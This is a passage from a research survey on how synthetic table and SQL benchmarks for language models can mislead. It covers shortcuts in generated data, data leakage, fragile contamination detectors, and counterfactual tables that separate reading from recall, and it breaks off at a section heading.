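Suppose a table has four columns, for names, shelf letters, numbers and dates, and no value appears in more than one column. If a cell picked at random contains a date, the cell directly below it also contains a date, and so does the cell 100 rows below. Reading the first cell identifies which of four equally likely columns it is in, which gives 2 bits of information about any cell below it, regardless of distance.

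If the rows are independent, as in most generated tables, a date in one cell shows that another cell in the same column holds a date, but not which one. This dependence is only in the column's format, so it does not help a model answer a lookup question without finding the row. A reader who already knows the column learns nothing about one cell from the other.

The published proof does not account for this last point. Xie and colleagues define their measure as the average of the mutual information at each position. But each position has a fixed column, so the mutual information there is zero when rows are independent. The result holds if one first pools the pairs from all positions, so that the column is unknown, as in the example above.

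If all columns share one distribution, as in the number tables of Mouravieff and colleagues, the pooled measure is also zero. Xie and colleagues' proof that dependence is equal at every distance assumes that rows are independent given their column. In a table sorted by date, nearby rows resemble each other more than distant ones, so dependence declines with distance at first. Xie and colleagues offer the theorem as a reason why training on tables improved models' handling of other long texts. The theorem helps explain why tables are unusually regular, but a generator that draws each column from its own fixed distribution makes them more regular still.

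### A precedent from database testing

Database researchers faced a similar problem before language models existed. When a query has several joins, the database's query optimiser chooses their order by estimating how many rows each step will leave. A poor order can make the query thousands of times slower. Classical optimisers assume that values are evenly distributed and columns are independent.

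Suppose 10% of the shops in a table of 1,000 are in Norway and 2% are in Oslo. For a query for shops in Oslo, Norway, an optimiser that assumes independence multiplies the two shares and estimates 2 shops. The correct count is 20, because every shop in Oslo is in Norway. Errors like this multiply when the database joins the result to more tables.

For many years, researchers compared database systems on TPC-H, a standard benchmark with generated data. The generator makes values mostly uniform and independent, as query optimisers assume, so the optimisers' estimates of result sizes looked good. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) used real film data from the Internet Movie Database and wrote 113 queries with many joins, now known as the Join Order Benchmark. All the systems they tested routinely made large estimation errors, which grew with the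 number of joins.

The analogy with language models is imperfect. An optimiser's formulas assume that columns are independent, but a language model has learned from text in which Oslo and Norway go together. Random tables might therefore overstate a model's ability, by leaving out correlations that would mislead it, or understate it, by removing patterns that it could legitimately use. For both optimisers and language models, though, more data from the same generator does not fix the problem. Ten times as many TPC-H rows would have had the same independence, and the optimisers would have looked as good as before.

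### Removing shortcuts by design

Some shortcuts are easy to prevent. Using new random names in every question stops a model from linking a name to an answer. Shuffling the rows keeps the answer from usually appearing in the same place. To balance the answers, a generator can choose the answer first and then build the table around it. For a counting question, it would draw a count uniformly from 1 to 10, add that many matching rows, and fill the rest of the table with rows that don't match. A model that always gives the same answer is then right only 10% of the time.

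Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ScaleLogic*, a logic-puzzle generator that combines several of these controls, to train models on proofs of a chosen length (*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*). Each puzzle lists facts and rules about one or two people and several candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The generator works backwards from each conclusion, adding the statements needed to support it until the proof reaches the chosen length. Every new statement uses a made-up property that appears nowhere else, so there is only one way to prove each conclusion.

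The generator then leaves one proof intact and damages each of the others by deleting a randomly chosen statement or, in the richer versions, reversing part of one. Each conclusion has only one proof, so a single damaged statement breaks it. This construction ensures that every step matters, as the clause check does for SQL queries. The generator also draws new names and five-letter nonsense properties for each puzzle and shuffles both the statements and the conclusions. To check the labels, Wang and colleagues ran an automatic theorem prover on 1,000 puzzles from each configuration, and all of them passed. A model can still reach the answer by ruling out the other conclusions instead of proving the right one.

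They also tested how much difficulty idle parts add by counting the training steps a model with 4 billion parameters needed to solve 90% of the puzzles. For proofs 24 steps long, the model needed 20 training steps with simple if-then rules and about 25 when the rules included words that had no logical effect, as in "if Alice is abcde and True, then Alice is bcdef or False". It needed 95 when the rules had two real premises to establish. Training effort is not the same as test accuracy, but the result supports the idea that a query with idle clauses looks harder than it is. This could also be one reason that S3Eval scores went up and down instead of falling as Lei and colleagues added filters and calculations.

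Filtering out bad questions can create new shortcuts. One example is the earlier query for the item with the largest stock among those over a certain price. If the generator keeps only questions in which the price filter changes the answer, the item with the largest stock overall is never the answer. A model trained on many such questions, or shown several solved ones, could learn to rule that item out without reading the filter.

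It is safer to keep both questions where the filter changes the answer and questions where it doesn't, and to label which is which. The model then has to read the filter to tell them apart, and the researcher can report a separate score for each kind. A model that scores 90% when the filter doesn't change the answer and 40% when it does is probably ignoring the filter much of the time, which an average of 65% would hide.

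### One query on several databases

The same problem affects text-to-SQL, where the usual test runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. A wrong query passes if it happens to return the same result as the reference on that database. Suppose the question asks how many different items appear in `goods`. The correct query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT item)`, which counts each value once. A model might instead write `COUNT(item)`, which counts every row that has an item, or `COUNT(*)`, which counts every row. If every row has a different item, all three return the same number.

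| Contents of the table | `COUNT(*)` | `COUNT(item)` | `COUNT(DISTINCT item)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original items | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with a second row for tilda | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, with a further row whose item is missing | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The original table has no duplicates, so all three queries return 5. The third table separates all of them.

Running the queries on more random tables catches some errors but not others. If ignoring a filter gives the right answer on half of all random tables, it will give the right answer on all five of five independent tables only about 3% of the time. But if the generator fills the item column with random strings, the strings almost never repeat, so `COUNT(item)` will agree with `COUNT(DISTINCT item)` on nearly every table, however many are tested. To distinguish the two queries, whoever writes the generator has to know that duplicates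 matter and include them.

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It analyses the reference query and lists the situations a good test database should contain, such as rows that pass and fail each filter, joins with and without a match, and missing values. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of requirements, then fills the tables to create these situations. Because this is slow for thousands of queries, the system first checks whether an earlier database already covers some of them. For example, a database built for a query about schools in one county already has rows that a query about another county should reject.

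In their example, the reference query counts the names of schools in Amador County, and the model's query counts school codes. The table has three schools in that county, one without a name, so the reference query returns 2 and the model's query returns 3. If the database forbids missing names, the two queries always agree, and Chen and colleagues let the user specify such guarantees before testing. This matters because a query that fails only on data that can never occur may be good enough in practice. Users can also choose whether the comparison considers duplicate rows. If it ignores them, `SELECT city` and `SELECT DISTINCT city` always count as the same query.

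*SynSQL* generates data from the English question instead of the reference query. A language model selects the relevant tables and columns and fills them with data, and another step criticises the result and prompts improvements. A system's query counts as correct only if it matches the reference on both the original database and the new one. Because this adds a second test, scores could only stay the same or fall. On BIRD, they fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, GPT 5.4's score fell from 40.0% to 25.9% with one version of the generated data.

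The ranking changed on Spider, where a system called C3 scored 77.8% and another called Graphix scored 77.5%. On one version of the *SynSQL* data, C3 fell to 72.1% and Graphix to 74.4%. The original gap was too small to mean much, so the reversal mainly shows that C3 had more queries that were right by luck.

Some of the losses may come from flaws in the new data. For 84 of 500 sampled BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing on the generated database. In 40 of these cases, the data lacked a table or column that the query needed. In others, the values had the wrong form, such as `owner` where the query looks for `OWNER`. When the reference query returns nothing, any wrong query that also returns nothing passes, and a correct query that ignores case can fail. A generator that starts from the reference query, as ParSEval does, can avoid these cases, but it will inherit any mistake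 in that query.

Researchers can use several tables in the SQL execution task too, by giving a model the same query on five tables and checking whether it gets all five right. This exposes shortcuts that work only on some tables, but ordinary mistakes also lower the score. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. A low score is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the errors fall on the tables where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the generator should record what the likely shortcuts would return for each table.

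## Leakage of questions, templates and generators into training

Besides using the shortcuts in the table and the query, a model can answer correctly because of its training data. For the `goods` query, whose answer is B 27, A 15, the data may have contained the exact question with its answer, in which case the model can repeat the answer without reading the table. It may have contained only the template, in other queries that filter, group, filter the groups and sort. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of questions from the same generator or a similar one, which gives the model practice with the table layout, the prompt wording, the answer format and the regularities of random data, such as columns without gaps.

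| What the training data contained | What the model can gain | Does a freshly drawn random table prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | The stored answer | Yes |
| The template | Familiarity with the steps that this form of query needs | No |
| Output of the same or a similar generator | Practice in the whole task, including its format and its shortcuts | No |

A leaked template matters most in text-to-SQL because the template is most of the answer. Scores on the older collections therefore fell when researchers split the data so that no query appeared in both the training and test sets. In SQL execution, a model that knows the template still has to find the values in the table.

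### Counting tables and templates

S3Eval's whole numbers range from 1 to 1000, so a column of 15 has 1000^15, or 10^45, possible fillings. If a developer trained a model on a trillion such columns, the chance that one of them matched the column in a new test question would be about 1 in 10^33. This protection holds only for tables generated after training. S3Eval-Standard is a fixed, published file, so a model's training data may contain its questions word for word.

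The queries are far less varied. S3Eval's General setting lists eight query skeletons, one for each combination of three optional parts (WHERE, GROUP BY with HAVING, and ORDER BY). The Easy setting has four templates.

A grammar fills in the clauses of the eight skeletons, so there are more than eight distinct forms. A rough count allows one condition per clause and no nesting. SELECT has 6 options, a plain column or one of five functions. WHERE also has 6, since it can be absent or use one of five comparisons. HAVING has 16, since it can be absent or compare one of the five functions with a number in three ways. ORDER BY has 13, since it can be absent or sort by a column or one of the five functions, ascending or descending. Multiplying these gives 7,488 forms, so a training set of a million queries would contain each form more than 130 times on average.

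Nesting and extra conditions greatly increase the number of query forms, but they combine the same few parts. Random values therefore guarantee a new table but provide almost no evidence that the query is new.

### Spider and Termite

Much of the evidence on leakage concerns fixed benchmarks, which have no such protection. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5's training data included Spider. For comparison, they wrote Termite, a new collection of 202 questions on ten databases. They built the databases by hand, matched them to Spider in size and naming style, and encrypted the files to keep them out of search engines.

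When a quarter of the column names in each database were hidden, GPT-3.5 restored 33% of them on Spider and 13% on Termite. On two Spider databases it restored every one. A model can guess some names from the other columns, which is presumably how it got 13% on databases it had never seen. The results varied widely between databases, so the 20-point gap is only about twice its standard error. Several Termite databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` and `galleria`, which may make their columns harder to guess for a model trained mostly on English.

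GPT-3.5 then wrote SQL for both collections. In a further test, Ranaldi and colleagues "disconnected" the tables by deleting the sample rows and the foreign keys, which declare the columns that link two tables. They expected that a model that had memorized a database would not need this information.

| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Spider, disconnected | Termite, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
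| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% | 91.1% | 62.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 22.7% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The first two columns are fairly good evidence. Termite has about 50 questions at each level, so chance could move one of its scores by about 12 points, but the gaps on easy and hard questions are larger. It is less certain that the two collections are equally difficult. Ten people who knew SQL tried to choose the right query from three options for a sample of questions, and averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. This rules out a large difference in difficulty for people, but the task was too easy to reveal a moderate one.

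The disconnection test is weaker evidence than Ranaldi and colleagues take it to be. The largest loss on Termite, 12 points, is on easy questions, which use only one table, so the missing links between tables cannot explain it. The loss must come from the missing sample rows or from chance, which is possible because 12 points is about six questions. On medium questions, Spider lost slightly more than Termite.

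### Rewording the question step by step

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models several generations newer than GPT-3.5, all from 2024 and 2025, on four text-to-SQL benchmarks. The test assumes that a model that has memorised a benchmark should do worse as a question's wording moves further from the original. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and a program ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's. One paraphrase of "How many singers do we have?" is "How many singers are recorded in the database?"

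On Spider, every model lost accuracy from the closest paraphrase onward, and by ranks 8 to 10 each had lost more than ten points. On BIRD, the newest benchmark, accuracy barely changed. Safarzadeh and colleagues summarise the trends with Kendall's tau, which compares accuracy at every pair of ranks. Tau is −1 if accuracy always falls as paraphrases become more distant, +1 if it always rises, and 0 if there is no trend.

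| Benchmark | Released | Average tau over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

Ten ranks make 45 pairs. A tau of −0.89 means accuracy fell in about 42 of them, and −0.35 means about 30. Tau measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so a model that lost a tenth of a point at every rank would still get −1.

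Leakage would explain the pattern, since the older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data. Safarzadeh and colleagues also tested other explanations. The distant paraphrases were not noticeably longer than the close ones. When a Llama model wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-5, the three systems the researchers re-tested on Spider still lost 6 to 8 points at rank 10. But Safarzadeh and colleagues call the link with age a correlation, because older benchmarks may differ from newer ones in other ways.

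Two of their printed examples suggest what those ways might be. A Spider question asks for "all distinct countries" of certain singers, and the paraphrase asks for "the unique countries". Given the paraphrase, the model left out `DISTINCT`, a keyword that appears in the original question. A model with no memory of Spider could make the same mistake, because the rewording removed a hint. *RingSQL* describes Spider's questions as rigidly phrased to match their queries, so rewording may remove many such hints.

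The BIRD example has the opposite problem. The original question mentions the Elementary School District, and the paraphrase says "DOC 52", which is the code that the query needs. GPT-5 saw the correct SQL when it wrote the paraphrase, and part of the SQL got into the question. If this happened often, the BIRD paraphrases were easier than the originals, which could have hidden a decline.

Rewording a question mainly tests whether a model remembers the exact wording. Safarzadeh and colleagues contrast their method with ConStat, a 2024 framework that can also compare a model's benchmark score with its score on new questions of the same kind. ConStat often found clearer signs of contamination with these new questions than with paraphrases. Models may therefore learn a dataset's patterns as well as its sentences, which is closer to template leakage.

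### Recognising the rows of a table

Public tables can leak into training data, just as questions can. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested models on eight widely used datasets, including records of the Titanic's passengers and measurements of iris flowers. In a completion question, the model gets a row with about a fifth of its values hidden and chooses the missing values from five options. In an existence question, it gets five complete rows and picks the one that is in the dataset. The prompt contains nothing else from the table, so the model cannot look up the answer there.

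Each question also comes in three altered versions. One resamples every column separately, which roughly preserves how often each value appears but breaks up the real rows. Another swaps the values within each column according to a fixed rule. The last replaces column names and categories with anonymous codes. If a model does well only on the real version, it has probably learned something about that dataset in training.

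Silvestri and colleagues report contamination in four of the eight datasets (Titanic, iris, a census table and a table of credit card clients). For the Titanic and census tables, they found it in every model in their summary, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. An older test, which asks a model to write out rows from memory, had not detected contamination in the census table, because every model tried got 0 of 250 rows right. On a synthetic control table, no model did better than chance, as expected from the counting argument.

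Silvestri and colleagues set a low threshold for contamination, because a model only has to beat random guessing on the real version. General knowledge can be enough. A reader who has never seen the Titanic table can infer a passenger's sex from the title "Mrs", and the altered versions remove this clue too. Measuring how far such knowledge can replace reading a table requires tables with altered facts. The test can also miss leakage. It found none in a mushroom dataset that has been public since 1981, and Silvestri and colleagues say that such a result never proves that a model has not been trained on the data. They also do not measure how much the leakage raises scores on ordinary tasks.

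### A million practice questions

None of these studies tests whether a model can do well on a generator's questions simply by training on its output, but Lei and colleagues tested this for S3Eval. They further trained StarCoder-1B, a small code model that had scored 37.4% on the Easy setting and 15.4% on General, on a million generated examples. Then they tested it on the tables from its training, on new tables of several shapes, and on new query templates.

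The trained model did substantially worse on new tables of every shape than on the tables it had trained on, and significantly worse on new templates. Lei and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully "hack" the benchmark by training on it, because a tester can always write new templates or use larger tables.

The drops show that this model's skill was partly tied to its training examples. They do not show that practice fails to raise scores on new material, which would require comparing the model's scores on new templates before and after training. If training had raised the score from 15% to 40% on new templates and to 90% on familiar questions, the model would still score 50 points lower on new templates than on familiar questions, despite a 25-point gain from practice.

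The result also depends on what the million examples contained. S3Eval's example command generates 50 questions per table, so a million questions would need only 20,000 tables. A developer could instead generate a new table for every question and use the whole grammar, which would leave a tester fewer unfamiliar forms to write. The *TAPEX* model did well on unseen tables after training of this kind, though its test queries came from familiar templates.

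Lei and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on examples. A much larger model trained by reinforcement learning could learn a procedure, such as applying the clauses in their order of execution and writing down the rows that remain. This procedure would work on new templates and larger tables, so the drops that Lei and colleagues rely on could shrink or disappear. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a large reasoning model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

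### Generators as practice grounds

By 2026, generators had become a common source of training data for reinforcement learning. They suit it well because each question comes with an answer that a program can check. The *ScaleLogic* puzzles, for example, were used for training from the start.

*RingSQL* generates training data for text-to-SQL from 32 templates and small generators that do not refer to any particular database. A program maps each database's tables and columns to named entities and attributes, fills a template with them and converts the result to SQL. It also fills a matching English template, which GPT-4o mini rewrites to sound more natural. This produced 5,000 question-query pairs over 160 databases, with 4,000 of the pairs for training.

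Training on these pairs raised the average accuracy of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from 67.2% to 69.8% over six benchmarks. The same training on human-written questions from either Spider or BIRD raised it to 68.5%. Five of the six benchmarks are Spider or variants of it, and the rewriting prompt included sample questions from Spider, so some of the gain may come from learning Spider's style. But accuracy also rose on BIRD, by an average of about five points. A few thousand generated questions were enough to change small models' scores on tests written by other people.

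Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, connect the generator directly to training. They use tasks like those in Reasoning Gym, a set of puzzle generators that Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025. One example is Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The settings, such as how many numbers there are and how large they can be, define a level.

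Faro and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. It learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. They therefore give each problem a "regret", which is zero if every attempt fails and otherwise equals one minus the share of successful attempts. A problem solved in two of eight attempts has a regret of 0.75, and one solved in all eight has a regret of 0. The program draws most new problems from levels with high average regret, changes the settings of those levels slightly to find harder ones, and also tries some random levels.

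After long training on one task, DICE, the proposed method scored 71.8 on levels the model had not trained on, against 33.3 for the compared approach. A gain this large means that practice on a generator can carry over to settings the developer held out.

S3Eval's configuration file has the same structure as these levels. A researcher who publishes such a file to make a test reproducible also gives developers training exercises ordered by difficulty. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has used them. If a model became good at SQL execution this way, its high score still shows that it can execute SQL, but is weaker evidence of other kinds of reasoning, since it may have had such training only in SQL execution.

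### Why detectors may miss it

Many contamination detectors check a trained model for questions on which it is unusually confident, on the assumption that it has memorised them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such detectors on six mathematics and science benchmarks, none of them about tables. They trained models on half of each benchmark and measured the chance that a detector would rank a question from that half above one from the other half, which is 50% for guessing.

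In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on worked solutions that included test questions. It averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model trained only on clean data. At this stage, the best detector ranked the pairs correctly 89% of the time, and several simpler ones did so about 75% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean questions. The best detector fell to 80% and the simpler ones to about 60% or lower, and with more training several dropped to about 50%, so the evidence of contamination had largely gone. The contaminated model still scored 45.5%, five points more than a clean model with the same reinforcement learning, and kept more than half of its earlier advantage.

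They traced the effect to clipping, a common part of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can move the model. When they removed clipping, the detector they examined kept nearly all of its accuracy. Because they changed nothing else in the training, this is good evidence that clipping caused the effect.

In another experiment, they took finished reasoning models and, as a last step, trained them on test questions with worked solutions. The models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, and almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions, because these resembled the ones they had trained on.

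Training on a generator's questions is even harder for these detectors to identify. A generator's questions all resemble each other, and a freshly drawn test question is never in the training set, so a detector that relies on differences between seen and unseen questions has no difference to detect.

In one experiment, however, training on the test questions did not inflate the model's score. When Wang and colleagues used these questions only during reinforcement learning, and not in the earlier training on worked solutions, the Qwen model scored 39.7%, against 40.5% with clean questions. But the reinforcement learning was short, and the results of Faro and colleagues suggest that long practice on one kind of task can have a large effect.

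### Defences

**Private templates.** A tester can keep some templates secret and compare scores on the public and private ones. The private templates may be harder, so comparing the gaps of two models is more useful than looking at one model's gap. Suppose an old model, released before the generator was public, scores 60% on public templates and 50% on private ones, while a new model scores 90% and 65%. The old model's 10-point gap estimates the difference in difficulty, and the extra 15 points in the new model's gap may come from practice. This works only if the difference in difficulty is about the same for both models. It would also miss the effect of practice in a model that had practised enough to handle any template.

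The private templates should require steps that the public generator lacks. For S3Eval, a template with a join would be a stronger test than another mixture of WHERE and GROUP BY. However, other researchers cannot check the test if the templates are secret. Testing a commercial model over the internet also sends the questions to the company that runs it.

**Held-out settings.** Testing on larger tables or deeper nesting than the published examples can expose a model that has memorised a narrow range, as StarCoder-1B seems to have done. The results of Faro and colleagues show that this is a weak defence against long training on the task. Larger tables are also harder for all models, so any drop in performance needs to be compared with the drop for a model that has not trained on the task.

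A tester can easily rule out leaked questions by generating them after a model's training has ended. To keep the templates and generator out of training too, the tester has to withhold the code until after the test. That works only once for each generator, since later models may have trained on the released code. Termite's files are public but encrypted. The encryption should keep them out of automatic collections of web pages, but Ranaldi and colleagues print the password in their paper, so anyone who wants to train on the questions can.

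**Reporting of training data.** Silvestri and colleagues want researchers to report contamination and interpret the scores more cautiously, rather than discard contaminated datasets. For generators, developers could usefully report whether they trained on the same generator or a similar one, with which settings and on how many examples. Such reporting is the only defence that directly addresses practice on a generator, but it depends on the developer's honesty because the detectors cannot confirm what the developer reports.

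Researchers can measure the effect in a model whose weights are public. They can train one copy on some of a generator's templates, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on the remaining templates. The difference in scores would show how many points practice adds for a model of that size, which is the comparison that the StarCoder-1B experiment needed.

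## Reading the table or recalling the facts

A model that has never seen the test questions can also answer correctly without reading the table, because the fact may appear in ordinary training text. For example, if a table lists Paris as the capital of France and the question asks for France's capital, a model that ignores the table can still answer "Paris" and be marked correct. But answering from memory is harmful when a company's table is newer than the model's training data, or when an analyst has changed some values to see what would follow.

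### Real, nonsense and counterfactual content

A researcher can make a counterfactual table by replacing some well-known facts in a real table with false but plausible values.

| Content | Example row (country, capital) | What a right answer shows | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | France, Paris | The model can answer, by reading or from memory | Any way to tell reading from memory |
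| Nonsense | qorv, mefu | The model read the table | Ordinary words, which may help a model read |
| Counterfactual | France, Madrid | The model read the table and kept to it | A pure test of reading, since the model must also set aside a fact it knows |

When tables have real content, the simplest check for recall is to remove the table and ask the same questions. *TableSeek* (2026) reports that scores on one benchmark are close to zero without the table, so the models could not have answered those questions from memory alone. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) applies the same check to questions about Wikipedia tables, and finds that the models rank in the same order by score as by how much the table adds. The check misses knowledge that is too weak to produce an answer alone but helps once the table narrows the options. For example,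 a model that cannot name a player's club may still pick it from four clubs listed in the table.

Counterfactual tables reveal this kind of help too, but they are harder to make. According to *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), the changed table must be self-consistent, and someone has to work out the new correct answers. Three annotators edited tables by hand for that study and produced 1,827 examples. If the tables form a database, a program can do most of this work.

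### A football database and its altered copy

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built such a test, called ContraTable, from a public database of football players, clubs, games and transfers. They copied the database and changed facts that a language model is likely to know, including countries' capitals and continents, clubs' home countries and stadiums, and players' citizenship and dates of birth. A program swapped the values in chains. For example, France might get Madrid, Spain might get Rome and Italy might get Paris, so each country has another country's capital. They changed linked fields, such as a country's name and its code, together, and shifted dates and numbers slightly. They left the records of transfers and games unchanged. Any query that runs on the original also runs on the copy.

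GPT-5.5 drafted the wording of 214 question templates, which Wang and Liu reviewed. They filled each template once for each database, giving 214 matched pairs, and a program computed the reference answers. Level 1 questions (61 pairs) require looking up a value in one row of one table. Level 2 questions (79 pairs) require a join, for instance from a club to its country. For Level 3 questions (74 pairs), the model must first find the relevant rows, such as a player's last transfer before a given date, and then compare, count or combine them.

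The prompt told the model to use only the tables shown and to give a short answer with a brief explanation. It always included the rows needed for the answer and a sample of other rows. These are the scores of five of the ten models, first on the original database and then on the altered copy.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
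| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7% → 98.4% | 92.4% → 72.2% | 59.5% → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing at Level 1, 10.1 points at Level 2 and 18.9 points at Level 3. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely on familiar facts more often as the reasoning gets harder. But GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose gap grew with each level. Six, including the other four in the table, had their largest gap at Level 2. This may be partly because Level 2 questions often ask directly for an altered fact, such as a club's country, while many Level 3 questions also depend on transfer records, which are the same in both databases. The weaker models also had fewer points to lose at Level 3.

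These gaps come from small numbers of questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's 18.9-point gap is 14 questions out of 74, too many to attribute to chance, and its 10.1-point gap is 8 out of 79. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, so even for this model there is only weak evidence that the gap keeps growing after Level 1. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost five questions at Level 2 and four at Level 3, which could also be due to chance. Its apparent gain at Level 1 is a single question. On the original table, it found the right cell but interpreted the question as asking whether the word "confederation" appeared there, and answered "No".

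### What else could widen the gap

Wang and Liu had GPT-4o mark the responses, including the explanations, against the reference answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives a reason to doubt such marks. It compares GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 50 answers to questions about passages, some of which contradicted what models know. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 among people. One passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The model repeated the advice, as it should have in a test of reading, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

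A judge with this bias would lower scores only on the altered database and so exaggerate the gap. Wang and Liu checked GPT-4o's marks by hand and revised its instructions several times. The perfect scores at Level 1 on the altered database also show that GPT-4o can accept false facts in simple answers. GPT-4o may be less reliable when a response gives the table's value and then adds a remark about the real world. Because a program had computed the reference answers, Wang and Liu could also have reported exact match on the short answer alone, which needs no judge.

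They did not ask the models to reason step by step, which probably lowered the scores at Level 3. Such reasoning may not shrink the gap, however. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about athletes' medals, using real and altered tables. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 56.6% to 69.9% on the real tables but only from 42.4% to 48.5% on the altered ones, so the gap grew from 14 points to 21. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap shrank slightly, from 13 points to 11.

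The real and altered questions in that study were separate sets of 578 and 699, not matched pairs, so one set may have been harder. Kulkarni and colleagues had GPT-4o write SQL for a database to run, showing it only the names of the tables and columns, without the altered values. The gap between the two sets was then 3 to 4 points, within the range of chance, so the questions were probably about equally hard, at least to translate into SQL.

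The models in ContraTable are also small. The two commercial ones are the cheap versions of their families, and the largest open one has 9 billion parameters. Larger models may have the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 had to answer using only a passage, it scored about 31 points lower on passages that made implausible claims than on passages that agreed with what it had learned in training. Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy out a sentence, which is similar to the result for the stronger models at ContraTable's Level 1.

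A more basic difficulty is that a gap does not show where the wrong answers came from. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed and report that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they give no count. They leave both a test without tables and a check of whether the wrong answers match the original database to later work. Some of the lost points could still be ordinary mistakes, which unfamiliar combinations make more likely. For example, a club with "Madrid" in its name but Italy listed in its row is confusing even for a careful reader.

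### Hiding the words and keeping the layout

Replacing a table's words with meaningless ones avoids any conflict with known facts. Ahmad and colleagues tried this with the nested tables of HCT-QA, replacing every column name and text cell with an uninformative term while keeping the layout. They made the same replacements in the questions and answers. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall over the returned values and is 1 for a perfect answer.

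| Model | Original text | Replaced text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.531 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.582 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.499 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.334 | 0.358 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.277 |
| Average | 0.472 | 0.420 |

The drop of 0.05 almost certainly does not measure how much of the score came from memory. The scores in the first column match those that Ahmad and colleagues report for their generated tables, so the test evidently used these tables and not the ones from real documents. A program made up the numbers in the generated tables. No model could have remembered an invented figure for milk imports, so the five models that did worse must have lost something other than stored answers.

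Replacing the words in a table removes clues that help a reader find a value. A reader who sees "2022" under "Import" knows that one is a year and the other a direction of trade. The question and the header contain the same replacement term, so a model can still match them, but the header no longer indicates what kind of value to expect. Labels such as "Average" matter even more in these tables because they mark the rows that summarise other rows. Without the label, a model may add a summary row to the items it summarises.

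Evidence from ordinary tables also suggests that headers matter. *NameGuess* (2023) examines abbreviated column names, which are common in company databases. *Columbo* (2025) cites the earlier paper's finding that abbreviation cut accuracy by 3.83% in table question answering and by 10.54% in text-to-SQL, even though the facts in the tables were the same. S3Eval's random headers probably do less damage, because an SQL query names its column exactly, while an English question about the "most expensive" item needs a header that a reader can connect with price.

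Nonsense strings are also harder to process. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, usually keeps a common word such as "chicken" whole but splits a string such as `gcrdvo` into several tokens. A table of such strings therefore takes up more of the input, and the model has to produce more tokens to copy a cell. As with longer answers, this makes failure under exact match more likely. At 99% accuracy per token, a model would copy ten one-token words perfectly in 90% of cases, but ten four-token strings in only 67%.

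The data type of the replacement values also matters. *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024) reports that replacing values in Wikipedia tables with arbitrary ones lowered scores sharply, and that replacements of the original data type lowered them less. A researcher who wants to keep a model from relying on memory, while changing little else about the task, should therefore replace a city with another plausible city name.

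### Invented names in a familiar structure

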